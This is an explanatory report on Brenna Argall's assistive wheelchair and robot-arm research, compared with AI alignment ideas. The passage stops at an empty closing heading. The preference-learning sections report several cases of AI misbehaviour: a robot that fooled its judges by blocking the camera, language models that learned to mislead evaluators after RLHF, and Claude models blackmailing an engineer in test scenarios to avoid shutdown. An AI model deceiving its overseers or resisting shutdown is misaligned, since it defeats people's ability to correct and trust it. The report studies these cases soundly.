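# Brenna Argall's robotics work, learning human intent and keeping humans in control

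## Argall's field and the alignment ideas compared with it

Brenna Argall is a roboticist who builds powered wheelchairs and robotic arms that share control with their users. She is a professor of computer science, mechanical engineering, and physical medicine and rehabilitation at Northwestern University, and she directs a laboratory inside the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital in Chicago. Her early research addressed the more general problem of teaching a robot to move by showing it a task and correcting its attempts. After 2011 she turned to people whose movement is limited by spinal cord injury, cerebral palsy, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles) and similar conditions.

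AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend. Like Argall, they ask how a machine can learn from human examples and judgements, how it can work out what someone wants, and how people can keep the power to stop it. Argall appears to have made no public statement on AI risk, alignment or regulation, and the comparisons here are this report's own.

### From teaching robots to assisting people

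Argall earned a mathematics degree from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002, with minors in music and biological sciences. According to Northwestern University's *Brenna Argall*, she then worked in computational biology at the US National Institutes of Health before returning to Carnegie Mellon for a master's degree (2006) and a doctorate (2009) in robotics.

Argall's doctoral research was on *policies*, the rules a robot or AI system uses to choose actions based on what it observes. Writing a policy by hand takes expertise and a lot of tuning. In *Learning Robot Motion Control*, a statement of her research aims, Argall argued that this holds robotics back because few people can develop robot behaviours, and those few are all engineers, so the field grows only in directions that engineers think of.

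Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning, is one way round this. The robot derives its policy from recorded examples of a teacher doing the task. It can still fail in situations the teacher never showed. In her thesis, *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* (2009), Argall therefore added corrective feedback, in which a teacher judges or adjusts what the robot did and this changes the policy. The feedback ranged from marking the motion good or bad to correcting it. She tried the methods on a Segway RMP, a wheeled robot that has to balance as it drives.

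From 2009 to 2011 Argall held a postdoctoral fellowship in Switzerland at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL), where she joined the Learning Algorithms and Systems Laboratory. *Learning and Adapting Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Correction* (Argall, Sauser and colleagues, 2010) describes how she extended the approach there to a humanoid robot with many joints, which a person could correct by touch.

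She moved to Chicago in 2011 to join Northwestern and the hospital, then called the Rehabilitation Institute of Chicago. In 2016 the US National Science Foundation gave her an early-career award for a project that combined the two halves of her career. The award was worth $525,000 over five years, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Brenna Argall Receives CAREER Award* (2016). The project studied robot learning from "motor-impaired teachers and task partners". In her thesis work the teacher could demonstrate the task, but in this project the teacher was also the user and might be able to send the machine only a few commands at a time. Argall told Washburn, in *Scientist Receives Prestigious National Science Foundation Award*, that her group would treat motor impairments "as an advantage rather than a constraint" for the learning algorithms, so that users could customise their own machines.

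The American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering elected Argall a fellow in 2023 (Northwestern Engineering, *Two Faculty Inducted into the AIMBE College of Fellows*, 2023). In an interview about the honour with the Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, she said she knew of only one other researcher in autonomous robotics with a laboratory in a hospital, and that working in a hospital led her to choose different research problems. Many robotics groups, she said, use a wheelchair as just another robotic platform, while her group runs its studies with people who have impairments sitting in the chair.

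### Driving a robotic arm through a breath tube

Argall has described the problem her laboratory works on in nearly the same terms for a decade. The abstract of her May 2023 talk, *Mobility and Manipulation Independence with Interface-Aware Robotic Intelligence*, opens with the shortest version: "As need increases, access decreases." People with more severe motor impairments stand to gain more from assistive machines but find them harder to operate.

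The difficulty lies in the control interface, the device through which a user commands the machine. People with good use of their hands drive a powered wheelchair with a joystick. Others use a head array, a set of switches around the headrest that they work by moving the head, or a sip-and-puff tube, which turns inhaling and exhaling into commands. A joystick is *proportional*: pushing it further makes the chair go faster. Many of the alternatives are *discrete*, so the user can only turn a command on or off. Argall told Fluck (2016) that operating a breath-controlled chair was "basically like turning a switch on and off", with the user setting either direction or speed at any one time. That is manageable in a wide hallway and much harder in a narrow doorway or a crowded restaurant. (Hardware varies: the sip-and-puff device in one of her laboratory's later studies was proportional, while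 the head array was discrete.)

Robotic arms are harder to control than wheelchairs because they move in more ways. An arm needs six degrees of freedom, three of travel and three of rotation, to place its hand anywhere at any angle. A three-axis joystick can command only three of these at once, so its user must switch between two *control modes*, one for each group of three. With a one-dimensional interface such as a breath tube, the user must switch among six modes, as Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020) explain in *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation*. To bring a spoonful of cereal from bowl to mouth, the user must raise the spoon, stop, change mode, move it sideways, stop, change mode again and level it before the cereal spills. Argall said in the 2023 interview that operating an arm this way can take more time and effort than having a caregiver do the task, which removes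 much of the reason for owning the arm.

Not everyone can use every interface. Of the eight participants with spinal cord injuries in Nejati Javaremi and Argall's study, one had no control of the upper limbs and could not use the joystick, and another, who needed a neck brace, could not use the head array.

Argall's remedy is to give the machine sensors and software so that it can do part of the work. In this approach, called *shared autonomy* or shared control, a person and a machine both determine the machine's motion. It requires *intent inference*, which means estimating a person's goal or intended command from the signals they give, and *arbitration*, the rule for combining the person's command with the machine's. If a wheelchair user steers left but the software computes that the safe way round a table is to the right, the arbitration rule determines where the chair goes. It may blend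 the two commands in some proportion, or it may assign the software particular subtasks, such as stopping before an obstacle, and leave everything else to the user. The proportion can be fixed, set by the user, or varied with the surroundings.

In Argall's work, "autonomy" can mean a robot's capacity to control its own movement or a person's capacity to live without depending on others. She used both meanings in the title of a 2016 seminar at Carnegie Mellon, "Human Autonomy through Robotics Autonomy," and the program of the BIOROB 2026 MedRob Workshop lists her for a talk with almost the same title.

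### How much control users want to keep

A more autonomous machine does not always make its user more autonomous. In the abstract of the 2016 seminar, which Payne (2016) reproduced in *Brenna D. Argall*, Argall called it "absolutely essential" to get the allocation of control right, because the robot is physically attached to the person or holding the person up. She also wanted the automation to be customisable to each user's abilities, preferences and budget. She assumed that insurers would not soon pay for a self-steering wheelchair, and was aiming for roughly the price of a laptop.

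Argall returned to the subject in July 2020 in an invited talk at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main research meetings. According to AIhub's *#ICML2020 invited talk* (2020), she reported that most users want to stay in control rather than have a fully autonomous machine, and that her laboratory aimed to let them decide how much control to keep. Three years later she told the hospital that if the software steps in at the wrong moment, "you're actually taking away agency from the person", the opposite of what the designer intended.

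Work by other researchers supports Argall on keeping the user in control. *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* (2024) describes a project that began with interviews and observation in the homes of people who might use a robotic arm. These potential users wanted time alone without a caregiver, and they wanted always to be in control of the robot. Most could operate only one or two degrees of freedom, so the team developed software that uses a view of the scene to suggest which movements of a seven-degree-of-freedom arm the user's two inputs should command at that moment. The person still controls the arm. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) treats a similar division of labour as a foundation of assistive robotics, with the person supplying the intent and holding final authority while the machine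 steadies the motion and avoids obstacles.

This evidence doesn't show how fixed the preference is. The people interviewed at home were also wary of fully autonomous robots failing, and someone who wants control for that reason could want less of it once a robot has proved reliable over a long period. Argall expected attitudes to change. In the interview with Fluck, she pointed out that drivers got used to lane and parking assistance before anyone asked them to accept a self-driving car, and said wheelchairs would do better to follow the same path. In IndustryWeek's *The Autonomous Wheelchair Could Soon be a Reality* (2020), she named the huge variability in patients' preferences as one of her laboratory's most interesting findings, and concluded that designers should offer options.

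### Four questions about a machine that adapts

If users differ and each user changes, a level of autonomy chosen once in the clinic will not stay right for long. In preliminary studies, Argall's group repeatedly asked participants whether they wanted more or less autonomy for a task and adjusted the system to match. The next step was to have algorithms make some of these adjustments on their own, and in her ICML talk Argall set out four questions that such algorithms raise.

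One question is what should count as feedback. A learning algorithm can treat a user's input as a reward, a label, a correction or a demonstration. The user can give feedback explicitly, or the software can infer it from how they operate the robot. Asking is more direct, but someone using a sip-and-puff device, which is controlled by breath, has to answer through the same limited interface they use to give commands. To study implicit feedback, Nejati Javaremi and Argall had 20 people, 8 with spinal cord injuries and 12 without, perform household tasks such as stacking cups and pouring cereal with a robotic arm, using a joystick, a head array and a sip-and-puff device in turn. After each task, the participants rated its difficulty.

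When people rated a task as harder, they issued commands more often, switched modes more and moved the arm less smoothly, all of which software can measure while the arm is moving. Heart-rate variability showed no relation to difficulty. For the injured participants, the smoothness of the arm's path was the best single guide, with a correlation of −0.47, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. That accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how hard they found the tasks, so software relying on smoothness alone would often misjudge when to help. The correlations were stronger among the uninjured, which is a reason not to test assistive software only on the people who are easiest to recruit. Age may explain part of the difference between the groups, however, since the injured participants averaged 45 and the others 27.

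Argall next asked how far the machine should trust the signals it receives from a person. Those signals pass through an impaired body and a limited interface, and either can mask or distort what the person meant. Someone pushing a joystick, for example, may send commands they never intended. The title of an award she won from the US Office of Naval Research in 2016 refers to allocating autonomy according to "measures of trust in the human". Most discussion of AI safety is about whether people can trust the machine, but here the machine also needs an estimate of how reliable the person's commands are. An arbitration rule that uses this estimate gives software grounds for discounting what a person told it to do.

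Both problems are harder because users change over time. A user tires or is in more pain as the day goes on, improves with practice over weeks, and may recover function or lose it to disease over years. An algorithm has to distinguish these changes, because a bad afternoon calls for temporary help and a worsening illness for a lasting change.

The last question was what happens when the person and the software learn at the same time, so that each has to keep adjusting to changes in the other. Argall described this co-adaptation as an open research problem. She also planned to make use of it with Sandro Mussa-Ivaldi, a Northwestern colleague whose group had built a wearable device that turns shoulder movements into commands. In their planned system, a robotic arm would start out highly autonomous and do less as its user grew more skilled, until the user had complete control.

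### The alignment ideas and where each will be compared

*Imitation learning* means the same in AI alignment as in robotics. For instance, a developer might train a language model to reproduce good answers that people have written. *Preference learning* is training a system on people's judgements of which of its behaviours is better. It is useful because a person can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to write either. Both are compared with Argall's work of 2006 to 2012, in which a teacher showed a robot a movement and then marked or corrected the robot's own attempts.

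An *assistance game* is a model in which a machine must serve a person's goals without being certain what they are. The machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence about those goals, which can give it reason to ask or hold back when the evidence is weak. The part of Argall's work closest to this model is her laboratory's research on intent inference between 2017 and 2023.

*Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction, override and shutdown. Alignment researchers worry that capable systems may lack it, because being switched off would keep a system from reaching almost any goal. *Human oversight* is people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and stop or change it. Oversight depends on the people as well as the system, so a machine that would obey a stop command still lacks oversight if nobody is watching it.

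This report compares corrigibility and oversight with the laboratory's studies, from 2017 to 2026, of how to keep a user in control of a machine that can also steer itself. In those studies, the person who operates the machine is usually also the one who oversees it and the one it is meant to help. With a widely used AI system, different people often fill those roles, and they may want different things from it.

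## 2006 to 2012: Teaching a robot by demonstration and correction

As she finished her doctorate, Argall co-wrote *A Survey of Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Argall, Chernova and colleagues, 2009), which sorts existing methods by how the teacher supplies examples and how the robot turns them into a policy, and ends with the limits of the approach. Three of those limits shaped her own research: examples never cover every situation, teachers perform tasks imperfectly, and a teacher's body differs from the robot's.

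Gaps in the examples are more or less unavoidable. As Argall, Sauser and Billard, in *Tactile Guidance for Policy Refinement and Reuse*, point out, nobody can demonstrate a task from every possible starting state unless the task is very simple. Imperfect teaching matters because it sets a ceiling. Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues (2020), in *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration*, note that a robot with nothing but demonstrations to learn from is limited to its teacher's abilities. (Argall's laboratory later tried recording demonstrations while safety software assisted the driver.)

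Roboticists call the mismatch between a teacher's body and a robot's the correspondence problem. A human arm and a robot arm have different lengths and joints, so copying the person's joint angles does not put the robot's hand in the same place. At EPFL, Argall's group reduced the problem by having the teacher steer the robot while it recorded data from its own sensors. But the teacher then has to plan movements for an unfamiliar body, possibly as a mirror image. *Learning from Observation* (2025) still calls the need for teacher and learner to share the same actions and dynamics a severe limitation. A language model that copies written answers largely avoids this problem because both teacher and learner produce text, but it still learns from incomplete examples and imperfect teachers.

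### How copying errors add up

Gaps do more damage in a task with many steps than in a single decision. A robot that makes a small mistake ends up somewhere its teacher never went, where it has no good example to copy, so it is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage, which they credit to earlier work by Ross and Bagnell:

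J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

Here π is the learned policy and π* the teacher's. J is a policy's expected total cost over a task of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1, and ε is the probability that the learner picks the wrong action in a situation the teacher visited. The square appears because there are T chances to make a first mistake, and each can add cost on every step that follows. For a learner that errs once in a thousand steps, on a task of 100 steps, the expected extra cost would be 0.1 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, but under the bound it can be as high as 10. On some tasks the extra cost really does grow this fast, so no one can prove a better general guarantee for plain copying.

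In their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the learner performs the task, the expert states what the right action would have been in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. After enough rounds, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to uTε, where u is the largest shortfall a single mistake can cause if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The gain is large when u is small, as on a road where a good driver can quickly steer back into the lane, but irreversible mistakes can make u as large as T, which removes the advantage. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proved that in the worst case, no method of questioning the expert interactively improves on plain copying.

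Argall had been collecting feedback on the learner's own runs since 2007. Her first method required less of the person than DAgger does, because the person only had to recognise bad driving, not name the right action.

### Flagging the bad parts of a run

Argall, Browning and Veloso introduced this method in *Learning by Demonstration with Critique from a Human Teacher* (2007). It starts with stored demonstrations that pair each observation with the action the demonstrator took. While driving, the robot repeatedly finds the stored observation nearest to its current one and copies the paired action. It also records which example supplied each action.

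After the run, a person reviews the robot's path and flags the stretches that went badly. The software traces every flagged moment back to the example responsible and makes that example count as farther away in future. To do this it gives each example i a multiplier, mᵢ, which starts at 1. The robot copies whichever example has the smallest value of mᵢ × d(z, zᵢ), where d is the distance between the current observation z and the stored observation zᵢ. Each flag raises the multiplier:

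mᵢ ← mᵢ + κ / d(z, zᵢ)

The constant κ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the distance makes the penalty heavy for an example recorded in almost the same situation, and light for one from a very different situation, which the robot used only because it had nothing closer. The robot then drives again, and the person can flag the new run.

The researchers tested this on a simulated robot that had to intercept a moving ball. On 100 starting positions it had not practised, the robot's success rate rose from 56% before critique to 70% after it, and its average run time fell from 2.73 to 1.96 seconds. The demonstrator's success rate was 62%.

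The learner therefore did better than its demonstrator, although over 100 runs an eight-point lead could easily be luck. In *Learning robot motion control from demonstration and human advice*, Argall, Browning and Veloso (2009) summarise the result as the learner coming to exceed its teacher. But the learner had two teachers, a hand-written program that gave the demonstrations and a person who gave the critique. It overtook the program, and the experiment did not measure how well the person could have driven. The result does show that a person's judgement can add something the demonstrations lacked, so the method can do better than an imperfect demonstrator.

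Later corrections undid some earlier ones. Penalising an example makes the robot use a neighbouring one instead. If that one also leads to bad driving and is penalised, the original can become the nearest again. Critique also only changes which stored action the robot picks, so it couldn't produce the right action if no demonstration contained it.

### Turning advice into numbers

Argall generated the missing actions from the robot's own attempts instead of collecting more demonstrations. *Learning Robot Motion Control with Demonstration and Advice-Operators* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2008) defined a set of *advice-operators*, small functions that each turn plain advice into a numerical change. One example, from Argall and colleagues' 2010 slides, is "Increase speed".

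The teacher picks a stretch of the run and an operator to apply to it. For every point in that stretch, the software keeps the robot's observation, calculates a corrected action and adds the pair to the training data. If a robot chooses an action thirty times a second, one piece of advice about a three-second stretch produces ninety new examples. Teachers could not specify ninety precise speeds, but many could see that the robot was too slow. The robot also does not have to return to the place where it went wrong, which *Learning Mobile Robot Motion Control from Demonstration and Corrective Feedback* describes as expensive and often impossible for a mobile robot. The teacher can also mark points as good, and the software then stores them unchanged.

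The 2008 study used a positioning task on the Segway. Advice improved both the robot's success and its accuracy, with results similar or superior to those from more demonstrations. *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control* (Argall, Browning and Veloso, 2012) reported a clearer advantage for feedback, which improved the policy more than extra demonstrations did and produced a smaller dataset. The two kinds of data also came from different regions of the robot's experience, as the compounding-error result would suggest. A competent teacher who gives another demonstration drives well again, and so seldom visits the situations in which the learner struggles.

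Argall wanted people who are not roboticists to be able to use these techniques, but the experiments did not test this. According to *Policy Feedback for the Refinement of Learned Motion Control*, one of the authors gave both the demonstrations and the feedback. Teachers are also limited to advice for which an operator exists. The paper eases this restriction by allowing new operators to be built from simpler ones, and it lists six basic and three composite operators. In *Teacher feedback to scaffold and refine demonstrated motion primitives*, Argall, Veloso and Browning (2011) also used feedback to join simple demonstrated motions into a more complex task that nobody had demonstrated, though only in simulation.

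### Correcting a humanoid by touch

At EPFL, Argall began having teachers correct the robot while it moved. The robot was an iCub, a small humanoid with five touchpads on one forearm and hand. When the teacher slid their fingers over the pads, the arm shifted at once and kept the adjustment for the rest of the movement. The corrected movement then became a new demonstration, weighted more heavily than the old ones.

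After five demonstrations of reaching for a ball, the robot picked it up on 86.7% of 15 attempts. Over three rounds of correction, its success rate was 100%, 100% and 93.3%, with one failed grasp in the last round. Correction by touch made a bigger difference on tasks the robot had never been shown. The original policy always failed when the ball was moved or replaced with a bottle. Policies built by correcting it succeeded on 93.3% of attempts with the moved ball and 100% with the bottle. Argall and colleagues stored these as separate policies because favouring the new data in a single policy would have effectively erased the original skill.

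In *Demonstration, Tactile Correction and Multiple Training Data Sources for Robot Motion Control*, Argall, Sauser and Billard explain that one person gave the demonstrations and another gave the corrections. The algorithm could not distinguish between the two people and gave more weight to newer data. They suggested that a later version might estimate how reliable each source was. The same issue arises on a larger scale when a developer trains an AI system on the judgements of many people, who differ in skill and often disagree.

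### From critique to preference learning

Preference learning, like Argall's critique, relies on people's judgements of what the learner did, but the judgements take a different form. In the standard version a person sees two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and picks the better one. The developer then trains a *reward model*, a program that gives any behaviour a score r, so that its scores predict the choices:

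P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Equal scores mean an even chance of either choice, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance that the person prefers A. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. A second stage, reinforcement learning, then adjusts the system's policy by trial and error to earn higher scores.

This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a comparison cannot show that both options are unacceptable. A flag in Argall's system marked behaviour as bad outright. Her flags also applied to particular moments, while a preference covers a whole clip or answer, and which part earned it has to be inferred during training. The main advantage of a reward model is that it can score millions of attempts no person has seen, whereas Argall's critic had to watch each run that needed correcting.

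Christiano and colleagues made the case for this approach at scale in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons between short video clips. A person made the comparisons in less than an hour. The movement would have been hard for anyone to demonstrate. Learning from comparisons avoided both the correspondence problem, which is how to map a demonstrator's movements onto a robot's body, and the limit set by the demonstrator's skill.

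Learning from human feedback was still limited by the person's judgment. In OpenAI's account of the 2017 work, a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. Argall's critic was less likely to be fooled this way, partly because the robot's whole path was visible and partly because her method only re-ranked stored actions and did not search for whatever would win approval.

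Language models can produce the same failure in text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen and colleagues gave people a few minutes each to judge answers from models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, the two-stage training just described. After the training, the share of wrong answers that the judges accepted as right rose by 24 percentage points on reading-comprehension questions and 18 points on programming problems, but the models had not become better at the tasks. The judges lacked time more than ability, and the models were small. People who could not do the tasks at all would probably fare worse, but the study did not test that.

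### Testing whether correction generalises

Leading developers no longer rely on preference learning alone. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trains its Claude models to behave well. The company trains them on documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why, then on high-quality answers to difficult questions, a form of demonstration, and then by reinforcement learning in a wide range of settings. This training still uses a preference model. AI laboratories have also greatly expanded reinforcement learning based on outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests.

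The study examines whether correcting a learner in some situations improves its behaviour in others, a question that Argall's experiments also raise on a smaller scale. Anthropic had found that Claude models sometimes did seriously unethical things in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had similar incentives to misbehave but did not. Its rate of misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%.

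The reasons in the transcripts made more difference than the actions. Training on answers the researchers had generated, in which the model worked through the ethics of its choice, brought the rate down to about 3%, and a larger set of such answers brought it to about 1%. But training on cases like the test did not improve the results of separate automated audits for misbehaviour in other situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had this kind of training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have the training.

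Training on a different dataset did generalise. In it, the model gives careful advice to a user who faces an ethical dilemma, rather than facing the dilemma itself. This dataset had about 3 million tokens (fragments of text), compared with 85 million in the larger set of test-like cases, but it improved the test results by as much and did better on an older version of the audit. The quality of the answers was essential. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

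Demonstration therefore still works for a capable model, but what the model learns depends on more than the action shown. Argall's robot did not use reasons. It copied the nearest example, and a flag on an example affected behaviour only in situations where that example was among the closest, so a person could trace which situations each correction affected. With a language model, developers have to find this out by experiment.

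The researchers also tried using the preference model to select the training transcripts, which worked even less well than the simple filter that had produced the 15% result. They think the preference model, like Claude itself at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios. A reward model can extend people's judgement to millions of new cases, but its scores are unreliable in kinds of situation that its training did not cover.

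Argall could check her simulated robot on 100 new starting positions because the task stayed the same and success was easy to measure. Anthropic's tests represented a much broader range of situations that nobody could list. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training directly on such a test can raise the score without removing the misbehaviour, leaving developers with one less way to detect it.

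## 2017 to 2023: Inferring what a user intends

Argall's early robots learned a task from a teacher. A robotic arm that shares control with its user may already be able to pick up anything on the table, but its software must infer which object the user wants. The user could state the goal, but Jain and Argall (2018) argued in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics* that explicit requests can add to the user's mental load. Their software instead estimates the goal from the commands the user already gives to move the arm.

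### From commands to a probable goal

Suppose cup A stands to the left of the robot's hand and cup B to the right, and each is equally likely to be the goal. People overshoot and make corrections, so say a user who wants A sends "left" 80% of the time and one who wants B sends it 20% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each goal's probability by the chance of the observed command under that goal, then rescales the results to sum to 1. One "left" raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8. Three in a row raise it to 0.8³ / (0.8³ + 0.2³), or about 0.985.

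Jain and Argall's method repeats this update as the arm moves. It also combines several kinds of evidence and lets the user change goals:

bₜ(g) ∝ ∏ᵢ P(θᵢ | g) × Σ P(g | g′) bₜ₋₁(g′)

Here bₜ(g) is the probability at time t that the user wants goal g, and each θᵢ is one current observation. The sum runs over every goal g′ the user might have had a moment earlier. Jain and Argall set the chance of switching goals at 10% per step, divided evenly among the other goals. Without that allowance, if the user changed their mind after a long run of evidence for cup A, that evidence would take just as long to undo.

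One observation is the distance from the hand to each object. The other is the command itself, which the software scores with a model of a roughly rational user:

P(u | s, g) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, u, g))

Q measures how well command u, given in position s, matches what the machine's own controller would do to reach g. β is how rational the software assumes the user to be. When β is zero, every command is equally likely under every goal, so commands give no information about the goal, while at a high value one command is nearly enough to infer it. Jain and Argall fitted a single β to pilot data and planned to fit one per user later.

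Multiplying the observations together treats them as independent once the goal is known. They aren't quite, because the user's commands bring the hand closer to an object. The software therefore counts some evidence twice, which tends to make it overconfident.

### Blending the two commands

The software measures its confidence, C, as the gap between the two highest probabilities. It then mixes the commands:

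u = (1 − α) × u_human + α × u_machine

The machine's share, α, is zero until C passes 0.3. It then rises in a straight line to 0.7 at a C of 0.9, and stays there. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out a subtraction, without which α would overshoot its own maximum. The laboratory's later papers include it.)

In the two-cup example, one "left" command gives a gap of 0.6 and the machine a 35% share of control. Three "left" commands give the machine its maximum share, 70%. The user always keeps at least 30%, but that may not be enough to stop the arm. If the machine has a 70% share and heads for the wrong cup while the user pushes equally hard the other way, the arm still moves towards the wrong cup, at 40% of the speed it would have if the machine had full control, until the user's commands lower the machine's confidence.

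Jain and Argall tested the method with 12 people who had no motor impairments and had never operated a robotic arm. The participants first watched an arm replay 30 recorded movements, each in a scene with two to four objects, and named the object it was heading for. The algorithm was confident and correct for more of the time than the participants were. The participants said "not sure" more often, and Jain and Argall thought assistive machines should be similarly cautious, because help towards the wrong goal is usually worse than no help.

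The participants then drove the arm with a joystick to fetch objects, pour from a container and put it away. With assistance, they finished faster and switched control modes less often. They were faster still when the software used their commands as well as distance. An older method based on the whole path so far started helping sooner, but it often still gave the old goal high confidence after the user had switched to another. Practice may explain part of the gain in speed, since the participants did the unassisted trials first, then those using distance alone, then those using both.

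Waiting for confidence also has a drawback, because the user's commands may not single out one object until the hand has almost reached it, when little work is left to share. If both cups are at the far side of the table, the machine could help by moving the hand forward before it can infer which cup the user wants.

### Choosing the most revealing control mode

The control mode affects how soon the evidence builds up. If the cups differ only in their left-right position, a forward command doesn't help the software tell which one the user wants. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots*, Gopinath and Argall (2020) had the software pick the mode in which the user's next command would reveal the most about their intent.

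For each direction in which the arm can move, the software simulates how the goal probabilities would change if the user moved that way. It then computes a score:

D = w × (Γ × Λ × Ω) + (1 − w) × Υ

Γ is the highest resulting probability, Ω the gap between the top two, and Λ the sum of the differences between all pairs. Υ measures how quickly the probabilities would keep separating if the movement continued. The weight w was 0.5. The software adds up the scores of the directions available in each mode and switches to the mode with the highest total.

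Eight people tried this with a six-jointed arm, using a joystick and a head array. One task was to reach for one of five objects, and the other was to pour out a cup's contents and put the cup down in a chosen place. Blending was always on. In some trials, participants could also press a button to have the software choose the mode, and they had to press it at least once.

This significantly reduced button presses with the head array, but with the joystick the extra requests cancelled out the saving in mode switches. Completion times did not differ significantly, and participants succeeded in 148 of 160 trials with the feature and 94 of 96 without it. Most participants preferred to have it, though only half called it user-friendly, perhaps because each request took two seconds or more to compute. Gopinath and Argall attribute the saved presses to the machine giving stronger help because it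 had better information. The evidence is thin, since the machine's average share of control rose only from 25% to 27%, which could be chance.

Some participants asked for a mode and then left it immediately without giving a command. They may not have understood that moving the robot in that mode would help the software infer what they wanted. *Active Intent Disambiguation, Control Interpretation, and Arbitration for Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, 2022) describes a later version in which the user and machine took turns. When the machine was unsure of the user's goal, it moved the robot to a nearby position or changed the mode so that the user's next command would be as informative as possible.

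Nine people used a sip-and-puff tube to steer a simulated robot in this way, over 432 trials. They needed fewer mode switches and less time than when the robot moved towards its best guess of their goal. Yet they rated the best-guess version more effective at helping them towards that goal. A robot that moves to gather information can look unhelpful to someone who does not know why it is moving that way.

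Gopinath calls these moves nudges and titles part of the dissertation's last chapter "Nudging for Human-AI Alignment". Gopinath also suggests there that nudging people "to behave in accordance to the model output" could close the gap between a poor model of human behaviour and how people really behave. With an assistive arm, this could mean teaching users which movements the software can interpret. But a system that could influence what people want might use the same method to make its predictions come true by changing people, which is close to the opposite of what alignment researchers want.

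### Commands the user did not mean

So far the software has taken each recorded command as the one the user meant to give. A person using a breath tube may puff hard when they meant to puff softly, or forget which breath does what. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2021), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, modelled the two kinds of error separately:

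P(a | φₘ) ∝ P(a) × Σ P(φₘ | φᵢ) × P(φᵢ | a)

Here, a is what the user wants the robot to do, φᵢ is the breath they intend, and φₘ is the breath the device records. The sum runs over every breath the user might have intended. P(φᵢ | a) accounts for confusion about the controls, and P(φₘ | φᵢ) accounts for physical slips. The researchers measured both for each participant by asking for particular actions and breaths and recording the responses.

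In the two-cup example, suppose the device records 30% of commands as their opposite. The chance of a recorded "left" from someone who wants cup A is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.62. For someone who wants B, it is 0.38. Three recorded lefts now give A a probability of 0.81, and the machine's share of control is about 38%. Software that ignored the recording errors would greatly overestimate its certainty, giving A a probability of 0.985 and the machine 70% of the control.

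Ten people tested the model by steering a simulated robot along a set path with a sip-and-puff tube. When the software was fairly sure that a command was unintended, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the inferred one. Each participant tried both versions and also drove without help, for 360 trials in all. Replacement significantly improved speed and success and reduced the reported workload. Trials with blocking were slower than trials without help. One likely reason is that users can eventually reach the right mode by repeating the wrong mode switch, but not if the software keeps blocking it.

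However, this was an easy test of inference, because each point had only one correct action and the software already had the path. Gopinath also reports in the dissertation that some participants realised a wrong command would be corrected anyway and began to exploit this. Once someone does that, their commands are weak evidence of what they intend, and the software relies almost entirely on its prior assumptions.

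Outside a simulation, nobody can give the software the user's correct next action, so Nejati Javaremi, Loke and Argall dropped that requirement in *Interface-Aware Assistance for 7-DoF Robot Arm Teleoperation*. Their software steps in only when a command would drive the robot's hand into a known object. It treats that command as unintended and substitutes its estimate of what the user meant, or blocks the movement if the estimate is too uncertain.

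Two people with spinal cord injuries tried it on a seven-jointed arm, which they controlled with a sip-and-puff tube to move a cup from a shelf to a table. Each made two attempts with assistance and two without.

| | Participant 1, unassisted | Participant 1, assisted | Participant 2, unassisted | Participant 2, assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
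| Collisions | 0, 2 | 0, 0 | 5, 6 | 0, 0 |
| Mode switches | 34, 49 | 33, 61 | 135, 126 | 171, 206 |
| Time (seconds) | 119, 167 | 124, 149 | 455, 528 | 350, 351 |

The clearest benefit was the absence of collisions. Mental workload scores hardly changed, falling from 52.3 to 49.5 for one participant and from 8.8 to 8.6 for the other. Both found the robot obstructive. The increase in mode switches may mean the software was substituting wrong guesses. Its uncertainty limit was high, at 0.9 on a scale where 1 means every action is equally likely. With four possible actions, an even split among three of them scores only 0.79, so the software could accept a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right.

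Argall has since applied the idea more widely. In *Interface-Aware Intelligence for Robot Teleoperation and Autonomy* (2023), a project summary, she argues that ignoring the physical source of a command artificially limits what a person and a robot can achieve together. The project also covers learning from demonstration, because an interface can distort a teacher's demonstration as well as a user's command.

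### When the goal is not on the list

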